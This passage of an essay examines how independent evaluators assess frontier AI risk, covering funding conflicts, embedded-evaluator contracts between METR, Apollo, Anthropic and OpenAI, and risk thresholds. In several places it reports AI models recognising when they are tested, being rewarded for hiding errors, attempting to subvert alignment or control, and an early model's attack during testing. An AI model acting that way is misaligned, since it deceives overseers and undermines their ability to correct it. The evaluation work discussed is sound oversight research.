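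Credit ratings are a closer match for that kind of judgement, since a rating is an opinion about whether a company will fail to pay its debts. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Sponsored drug trials

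Medicine has by far the most evidence on sponsorship. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers had only four papers on side effects and couldn't tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

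Some of the gap may not be due to bias, because companies might mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to believe in. But in six of the papers the reviewers could also compare each study's conclusions with its own results, and these agreed less often in the sponsored studies, which a preference for promising drugs wouldn't cause.

The sponsored drug studies were no worse than the others by the usual checks on method, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets the real drug. The reviewers concluded that standard checks can't explain the bias. *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (University of Sydney, 2017) reports that they think sponsors may influence results through the way they frame the question and design the study. A developer could likewise run a faultless test for something its model was never going to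 do, and a reviewer who checked only how the test was run would find nothing wrong.

### What researchers have measured in AI

Nobody seems to have run either kind of study on AI risk. The closest recent work concerns social media, where academics also depend on companies for data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. About 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that fell under the journals' disclosure rules, and fewer than half of those papers disclosed it. Of 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one.

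An editor with an industry tie also handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers mentioned the tie. The definition of a tie is broad, since writing one paper with a Google employee counts. But when the researchers checked their method against editors' CVs, public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors, so the true share of papers with ties is probably higher.

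Papers with industry ties were common in research on why people share false news, and rare in research on how the platforms work. We would expect this if companies preferred studies of their users to studies of their products, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't show that the money caused this pattern.

Ties to companies are easy to count in AI research. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language technology from 2000 to 2024 and found that 28% had at least one author employed by a company. In 2024 the share was more than a third. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counted only acknowledged funding and found that large technology companies had funded about 10% of papers at ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2022. Neither study tested whether the papers' findings favoured the companies.

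Disclosure is patchy here as well. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the main association for language technology doesn't require authors to declare conflicts, and suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes an article in which seventeen authors argued for basing AI regulation on evidence. The article didn't disclose the industry affiliations of five of them, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders.

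Some evidence suggests that interests influence what people study. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with new models against 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Developers said little about social harms, and less over time about bias and environmental costs, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. In interviews, developers' staff said these disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule. Only the developer can provide some facts, such as where the training data came from, so nobody else can fill the gap when a company leaves them out.

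Academic independence doesn't guarantee better coverage of AI risks. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with high-risk uses of AI. No paper from either group covered addiction to AI systems or people forming relationships with them.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of test scores, covering 101,955 published results. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and the developers supplied none. For 98.2% of all combinations, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no other score to compare it with. Where several parties had reported, their scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of combinations. The paper doesn't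 show whether the developers' scores were more flattering.

Nobody has measured whether developers report better safety results than outsiders do on the same test with the same settings, whether evaluators who depend on developers for access give milder verdicts, or whether evaluators whose donors worry about AI risk give harsher ones. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* calls for research on when and how evaluators can be swayed. A foundation could run one such experiment quite cheaply by sending the same risk report to 60 qualified reviewers, telling half of them that the developer will see their names, and comparing the verdicts.

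### The case for assessors with a stake

As defenders of developers point out, having an interest in the result doesn't make an assessor wrong. Motives hardly matter for tests that readers can check, but they matter a great deal for choices that readers can't see, such as which transcripts the company searched, and for bare judgements like the 1 in 200. Assessors with an interest also sometimes report against it, as Anthropic did when it raised its own risk ratings.

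Outsiders who know less also make mistakes, and these can be larger. Suppose the invented model really would lead to three more successful hospital attacks a year. Five outsiders guess 0, 1, 3, 7 and 10, and five employees guess 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. The average outsider is wrong by 3.2 attacks and the average employee by 1.6, so a client who can afford one assessor should probably hire the employee. But the outsiders' median is 3, which is correct, while the employees' median is 1. Combining opinions cancels errors in different directions, but not errors that all go the same way. The employees' agreement also makes them look reliable. Outsiders who share a funder and a social circle could similarly agree on an estimate that is too high.

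The threat of lawsuits and lost customers gives developers a real reason to be careful, but often too weak a one. Suppose a company worth $50 billion thinks its model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. If delay would cost it $1 billion, it gains by going ahead. Its expected loss is even smaller if nobody can trace the harm to its model, as is likely with the hospital attacks. Arthur Andersen had one of the best reputations in accounting, but the risk of losing it didn't keep the firm honest, and the loss destroyed it.

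Legal risk can also discourage a company from looking for risks in its own systems. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US government agency NTIA, reports some businesses' concern that forcing companies to publish their internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough. The agency accepted that internal assessments were more mature than independent ones at the time, but thought they were unlikely to be enough by themselves.

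### Who picks the assessor and who pays

Excluding everyone with a conflict would leave hardly anyone to do the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) rejects a blanket ban on people with past ties to developers. It proposes that evaluators should, at minimum, keep full control over what they write, declare and manage their conflicts, and take no payment that depends on the result. These terms are sensible, but an evaluator could meet all of them and still know that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

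When developers choose and pay their evaluators, those who are quick, cheap and pleasant get more work, even if no one asks for a false report. This may be less of a problem while there are only a few dozen evaluators and some have more offers than they can accept. It will get worse if demand for audits attracts firms that compete on price.

Assessors can avoid relying on developers' money by funding their work through donations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, including those done in partnership with OpenAI. According to its donation page, METR also can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. AVERI accepts money from such employees unless they are executives, and Brundage defends this on the grounds that they "know where the bodies are buried".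 In August 2026, METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, roughly seven times what the US government's testing centre gets in a year.

Few evaluators can raise that much, and donations are unreliable. Redwood Research took in $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Donors also have views, and an evaluator that depends on one donor has a reason to please them. Industry money can also reach evaluators indirectly. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which the newsletter values at up to $37.8 billion. They have named no recipients, but if foundations pass some of it to AI safety groups, the budgets of Anthropic's critics will rise and fall with its share price. METR still needs developers to give it access, whoever pays its staff.

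A common fund comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would select and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. They want the developers' Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial funding. If payment stays voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop paying.

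The proposal also leaves out two of Gujarat's four changes, the repeat measurements and the pay for accuracy. Repeat checks would need to be much more frequent for AI. An auditor who falsified 15 readings in Gujarat, each with a 20% chance of a check, ran a risk of

$$1 - 0.8^{15} \approx 0.96$$

that the colleges would remeasure at least one. An AI evaluator that writes three reports a year would run a risk of only 49%. Since there are so few reports, the fund could afford to have a second team repeat some of the tests in every one of them.

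Under the licensing model, the state sets safety goals and licenses private verifiers, who compete to certify developers. A bill in the US House would make this compulsory for the largest developers, and Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still choose and pay their verifier. Evidence from Gujarat suggests the objection is serious. Auditors there needed a licence that the regulator renewed every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Even under those rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

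Supporters of licensing seem partly aware of this problem. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for other harms, and concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. A regulator could still license verifiers but assign them to developers itself.

AI Frontiers recommends mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to hire strict assessors and charge careless developers more. This suits harms like the hospital attacks, which are frequent enough to price and usually small enough for an insurer to cover. It is much less suited to a disaster that would bankrupt the insurer, for the same reason that applied to the $50 billion company.

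Insurers may also be unable or unwilling to assess AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers in that market learned to price risk without building the means to verify it. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that standard forms for excluding AI from policies came into use in January 2026.

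These arrangements all address financial interests but not commitment to a cause. To deal with that, whoever picks the assessors can choose people known to disagree. The US nuclear regulator did this when it put a critic of its reactor study and an industry researcher on the same review group.

An assessor's independence can fail without anyone breaking a rule, so it helps to know what failure would look like from outside:

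| Arrangement | Who picks | Who pays | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an evaluator | Developer | Developer | Fees too low to cover the testing described, results just below the developer's own thresholds, a new evaluator after every harsh report |
| Donation-funded evaluator | Evaluator and developer, by mutual consent | Donors | Reports that never surprise the main donor, projects that stop when one grant ends, no criticism of the companies that give most access |
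| Common fund | The fund | Developers, jointly | Contributions that drop after a critical report, the same two or three assessors rotating among the same companies |
| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer, from a list | Developer | Business moving to the verifier with the highest pass rate, no verifier ever losing its licence |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | The same premium for careful and careless companies, policies that exclude the harms in the risk report, questionnaires in place of inspections |

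## Agreeing on access and the right to publish

A developer decides what an evaluator can see, no matter who pays the evaluator. A university group with an ordinary subscription to the invented company's model can publish anything it finds, but it can't check the 1 in 200 figure without the test records, a copy of the model with the refusals switched off, and an hour with the people who made the guess. The company can provide all of this on its own conditions. That would make the group's report better informed, but the company could withdraw the access if it disliked the report.

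METR (2026) accepted a bargain of this kind in June, when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied a version without guardrails and the raw text of the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers don't get. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about the results. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post, which let readers take them into account, but readers still had to trust that METR would have refused to publish anything OpenAI had softened.

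Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which makes their tests less rigorous.

### Testing before the model is finished

Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because developers often use a model internally long before customers do, and a misaligned model could cause harm during that time. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. Another problem Apollo cites is that models can recognise when they are being tested. It concludes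 that evaluators should work inside the company with the same access as employees.

The incidents of 2026 support this. The Hugging Face attack and the January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 both happened during the developers' own tests, so someone who received only the finished models would not have learned of either. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument, so it stood to gain from the conclusion, but anyone can check the dates.

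The argument is weaker for harm that customers do. Criminals who attack hospitals will use the released model, so that is the right one to test. Testers need a version that doesn't refuse requests more than they need to work inside the company. Embedded evaluators matter most for threat models in which the harm starts inside the company.

They also help with the more ordinary problem that an outsider who has to request each document can't ask for one nobody has mentioned. An evaluator who worked from the list in Anthropic's first search would have missed the January attack too.

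### From pledge to contract

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Both companies were under pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives".

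The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models and to have an internal team, then an independent outside auditor or evaluator, check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems are fixed.

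Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing. A company could therefore keep its promise by using an auditor who sees far less than an employee does. This matters for OpenAI, which in November linked its agreements with evaluators to the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge in its announcement, and suspects that the company is retreating from it.

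Meanwhile the companies were negotiating with evaluators, mostly over publication. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* carries a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Their concern is reasonable, since evidence of how dangerous a model is can also show a rival how to build it. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any removed text or limits on access. Anthropic, which had become more flexible in the talks, announced its agreement with METR the next day.

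### The terms side by side

Anthropic set out its terms in a post, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). OpenAI made a separate agreement with each of its four evaluators on 16 November, and Apollo published the most detail about its agreement.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company computers and office space | Six people, for four months |
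| What they can see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams see them | Code, data, training records and unfinished versions of models, as needed to check four agreed claims |
| What they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and dates, and anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
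| Conversations with staff | Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports after OpenAI has asked for removals |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
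| What evaluators can say about removals | Whether they were justified, without revealing the content | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

The two agreements differ most in the access they give by default. METR's team at Anthropic can see everything except a few listed categories, while Apollo's team at OpenAI can see only what the two sides have listed. Apollo's team therefore has to know in advance where to look. The agreements are more alike on publication.

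Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR is also one of OpenAI's four evaluators. For a similar reason, METR's six evaluators can't share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets, but it also means that the six can't ask most of their own organisation whether they have made a mistake.

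A company without a veto over publication can still remove a lot, as Anthropic did from METR's November assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research. Under Apollo's terms, Apollo might report that training had rewarded a model for hiding its errors while OpenAI removed the records that showed it. Readers would then have to take Apollo's word for the finding, though Apollo could tell them that OpenAI had removed the records. METR used this freedom in its review of Anthropic's 2025 report, where it saw the removed passages and judged that the removals were justified on balance.

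### The other evaluators

Anthropic groups evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

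Anthropic has given the weakest publication rights to the specialists reviewing its most dangerous subject, on which METR says it lacks expertise. Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed review could help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic could remove those details without having a veto over publication, which is the arrangement it has with METR. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

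OpenAI's other agreements vary just as much. METR will study misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, which gives it more freedom than a list of agreed claims would. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

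Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for those researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The work may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

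### What Apollo can publish

Apollo's pilot tests whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests did not bring it out.
- No model attempted it while staff were using the model internally.
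- Monitors would have detected the reasoning behind it.

Apollo needs the rewards and training data to check the first claim, and records of everyday use inside OpenAI to check the claim that no model attempted subversion there. An evaluator with only the finished model could test for subversion but could learn little about training or internal use. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will provide training runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and will let Apollo question intermediate versions of its models.

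The strictest rule covers what employees say. Apollo can't publish anything it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo could check the monitor's records for a gap or ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If the records are outside the agreement and OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report that the monitor was off.

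The rule has a benefit, because engineers can be wrong and a careful evaluator would want to confirm what they say anyway. But it also lets the company find out what its staff are telling the evaluator, and on a small team the company can probably guess who said it.

Apollo calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. This right matters most when the work goes badly. It allows statements like Apollo's public complaint about OpenAI in December. An evaluator without it might have had to keep quiet or break its contract.

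### Staff who talk to evaluators

At the start of October, six weeks before it signed with Apollo, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It first said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Some of this involved work with an outside evaluator.

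Two of the three linked their dismissals to their dealings with evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the reason OpenAI gave was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

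OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. In the statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company also said that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

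Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI hasn't published what it found. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. If one of the three had told METR something that OpenAI considered secret, OpenAI could call it mishandling information while the employee considered it part of the job. They would then disagree about what employees were allowed to share and whether anyone had explained the limit.

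Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The three employees also feared that OpenAI would retreat from its promise on embedded evaluators, and Korbak thinks it did, based on the November terms. They warned of a chilling effect on colleagues too, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did can't know how to avoid doing it.

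In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo gave up equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Two other safety researchers reportedly lost their jobs there that spring for alleged leaks.

California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on the most serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to independent evaluators such as METR, so employees who make them have to rely on whatever the company has agreed.

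The wording on staff conversations is one of the most important parts of an agreement. Anthropic's general permission to talk to METR's team, with listed exceptions, protects employees because they don't have to guess which facts they may share. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is much less helpful to a worried employee whom the company hasn't approved, because if that employee contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

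A stronger agreement would add a promise not to punish anyone for an honest statement to an evaluator, and would let the evaluator hold interviews without telling the company who took part. Even then, the company could cite another reason for dismissing someone, and outsiders would struggle to prove the real one.

### Whether the access is enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's reading.

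How much this matters depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose each of the six reads 100 transcripts a day and does nothing else. In a five-day week they read 3,000. If 1 transcript in 1,000 shows a certain fault, their chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

So six people can find common faults quickly, but nobody will find incidents as rare as the four in Anthropic's wider search by reading at random. The six would need AI to find such incidents, so their results would depend partly on how well it recognises misbehaviour.

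John Strand, who owns a security company, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week, because companies rarely give outsiders this much access voluntarily. Krell agrees it is real progress and would judge it by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve, which seems the right test for a pilot.

OpenAI has been accused of giving evaluators narrower access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees point out what evaluators are missing. The space shuttle case supports her, since Richard Feynman might never have heard the engineers' estimate if NASA's managers had chosen whom he met.

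OpenAI answers that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. These are fair points in defence of a pilot, but they don't make the access "employee-like", because employees don't need permission to talk to each other. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion, but he is also glad that OpenAI has voluntarily given credible evaluators valuable work.

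Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff and rely on them for explanations may also come to accept the company's assumptions. Bank examiners are a discouraging precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision, and he found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks. METR and Apollo lack even the state authority that those examiners had.

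Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but it would lose the knowledge they had built up. A four-month stay like Apollo's gives evaluators less time to absorb a company's outlook, but also less time to learn where the problems are. Having several evaluators with different terms may be the best protection available, because one that has become too lenient will stand out from the others.

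Laws may eventually make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that from January 2028 Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The EU's code of practice already requires its signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't define "appropriate" access. Until someone does, the autumn 2026 agreements will probably serve as the model.

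### Questions to ask about a contract

Someone who reads an embedded evaluator's report, or is about to sign such an agreement, can learn most of what matters from a few questions:

- What did the evaluator ask for and not get? If the report is silent on this, find out whether the evaluator was free to answer.
- Who chose the employees it interviewed, and could others come forward without the company knowing?
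- What happens to an employee who tells the evaluator something the company would have kept quiet?
- How long can the company hold the report for review? A long delay can work like a veto if the next model is out before the report is.
- What can the company remove, and can readers tell where it did? METR included a statement in its spring 2026 report on four developers that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing the companies had removed was important to its conclusions.
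- Can the evaluator publish a report that it couldn't reach a conclusion?
- If it finds something dangerous halfway through, whom can it warn, and does that person have the power to stop the work? Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry no weight in a developer's decisions.
- Who can end the agreement early, and would the public find out?

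## Advising governments and deciding how much risk is acceptable

Suppose the evaluators get all the access they want and agree with the invented company that its model would lead to three more successful hospital attacks a year. The right decision about releasing the model would still depend on how much cheaper software is worth and how bad it is for a hospital to lose its files for a week. People who are good at testing models have no special insight into either question.

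### Measuring a risk and accepting it

In the 1970s, American regulators, industry and campaigners fought over chemicals such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Congress then asked for a study of how government agencies assess such risks, which became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Its committee defined risk assessment as using the available facts to describe the harm a hazard does to people's health, and risk management as weighing the possible responses, including their costs and politics, and choosing one. That choice requires value judgements about which risks are acceptable and which costs are reasonable.

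The committee divided assessment into four steps, which fit the hospital example quite well:

| Step | For a chemical | For the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Does it cause cancer? | Can it help with an attack on a hospital? |
| Dose-response assessment | How much more cancer does each dose cause? | How much does its help raise an amateur's chance of success? |
| Exposure assessment | How many people take in how much? | How many amateurs try, and how many get past the safeguards? |
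| Risk characterisation | How many extra cancers, and how sure are we? | Three more attacks a year, and how sure are we? |

An industry group had proposed a separate science panel to assess risks. The committee, which included a trade union official and a chemical company employee, agreed that regulators should keep assessing risk distinct from deciding how much is acceptable, both in their minds and on paper. But it didn't want a separate organisation, because the people doing the two tasks need to talk to each other and it found no clear evidence that separation helped. It thought the main problem was a lack of data, which no reorganisation would fix.

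AI developers also assess risks and decide how much risk is acceptable within the same organization. The committee's advice doesn't justify this, because it was about regulators, which did not sell the chemicals they assessed.

### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't assess a risk without making value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

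Let $C_d$ be the cost of delaying a model that turns out to be harmless, $C_r$ the cost of releasing one that turns out to be dangerous, and $p$ the probability that it is dangerous. Delay has the lower expected cost if $p\,C_r > (1-p)\,C_d$, which means

$$p > \frac{C_d}{C_d + C_r}$$

Suppose the company's sales director and a hospital regulator agree that there is a 10% chance the model is dangerous and that a needless delay would cost $20 million. The sales director estimates that a dangerous release would cost $60 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The regulator counts cancelled operations and harm to patients, and estimates $380 million. The sales director should therefore delay only if the probability of danger is above 20/(20 + 60), or 25%, and the regulator only if it is above 20/(20 + 380), or 5%. At 10%, the sales director would release the model and the regulator would delay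 it, though neither has misread the evidence. More testing would settle the disagreement only if it moved the probability below 5% or above 25%.

One reply is that scientists should report the 10% and let other people decide. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of 10% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. His argument is slightly overstated, because a scientist could report a wide range and run very little risk of being wrong.

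Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make choices about acceptable risk long before they have a result to report. Her example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to rats for two years and counted the liver tumours. Pathologists have judged the same slides at least three times, for Dow, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the paper industry, and got different numbers each time. The seven pathologists in the last group couldn't agree, so they voted.

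A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as cancer will raise some false alarms, which cost industry money, while one who counts none will miss some real tumours, which may harm other people's health. The pathologists could see signs of poisoning in the livers of the rats on higher doses of dioxin, so hiding which rats had received it would not prevent bias as it normally does. After the third count, the state of Maine relaxed its limit on dioxin.

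AI testers face the same kind of choice. Suppose the invented model took over three practice networks out of ten, and got into two others but stopped because a tool crashed. The testers can report three successes or five, and readers of the risk report will see only one number. Testers also choose a standard of proof. In the earlier example of an uplift study, 3 of 20 people succeeded without the model and 6 of 20 with it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about 23% of the time, so the study found no significant effect by the usual 5% standard. A tester who worries more about missing a danger might reasonably use a looser standard.

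Some philosophers think scientists can keep their values out of their advice by stating every uncertainty and assumption, as the UN's climate panel tries to do. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* disputes the example and argues that the panel still has to translate its findings. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also thinks that advisers to policymakers can't avoid value judgements, partly because of the form their reports have to take. When Anthropic called its misalignment risk "low", although it thought the evidence could plausibly support "very low", it was judging which mistake would be worse.

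Careful wording still helps a great deal, because readers can correct for choices they can see. The National Research Council also recommended that agencies settle the most common choices in advance and publish them as guidelines, while leaving room for unusual evidence. For example, an AI regulator could rule that an attempt that fails only because a tool crashed counts as a success. That would settle the choice before testers knew which developer's model it would count against.

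### How developers draw the line

A developer's safety policy usually contains thresholds, levels of capability or risk beyond which the company promises to act. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) distinguish several kinds in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold limits what a model can do without adequate safeguards, while a red line rules out an ability regardless of safeguards.

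Developers mostly use capability thresholds. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends that they start from a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those, which are easier to check. Suppose the invented company will accept at most two more hospital attacks a year. Its safeguards turn away half of the 2,000 amateurs, so 1,000 still get help. To stay within the two-attack limit, the model can raise their success rate from 1 in 500 to at most 1 in 250, because 1,000 × (0.004 − 0.002) = 2.

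The staff then have to guess which test score corresponds to 1 in 250. If they settle on two practice networks out of ten, their model scores too high, because it took over three. They can hold it back, or improve the safeguards until only a third of the amateurs get help, which also brings the estimate down to two attacks. Matching test scores to success rates takes technical knowledge, but choosing a limit of two attacks rather than one or ten does not.

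The wording of a risk threshold can matter as much as any number in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that calls a model's risk critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a disaster on the company's list. The company will stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk, but it weighs lower risks against the benefits. Read strictly, this rule would not count a model's risk as critical if the model made a disaster much easier but some other tool also made it possible.

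Many developers measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they use inconsistent baselines. If the baseline is whatever is already on sale, it rises with every release. Suppose five companies in turn each release a model that causes one more hospital attack a year than the best existing product. Each company stays within a limit of two additional attacks a year, but together the releases add five. A baseline fixed at a certain date would prevent this.

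### Who should choose the limit

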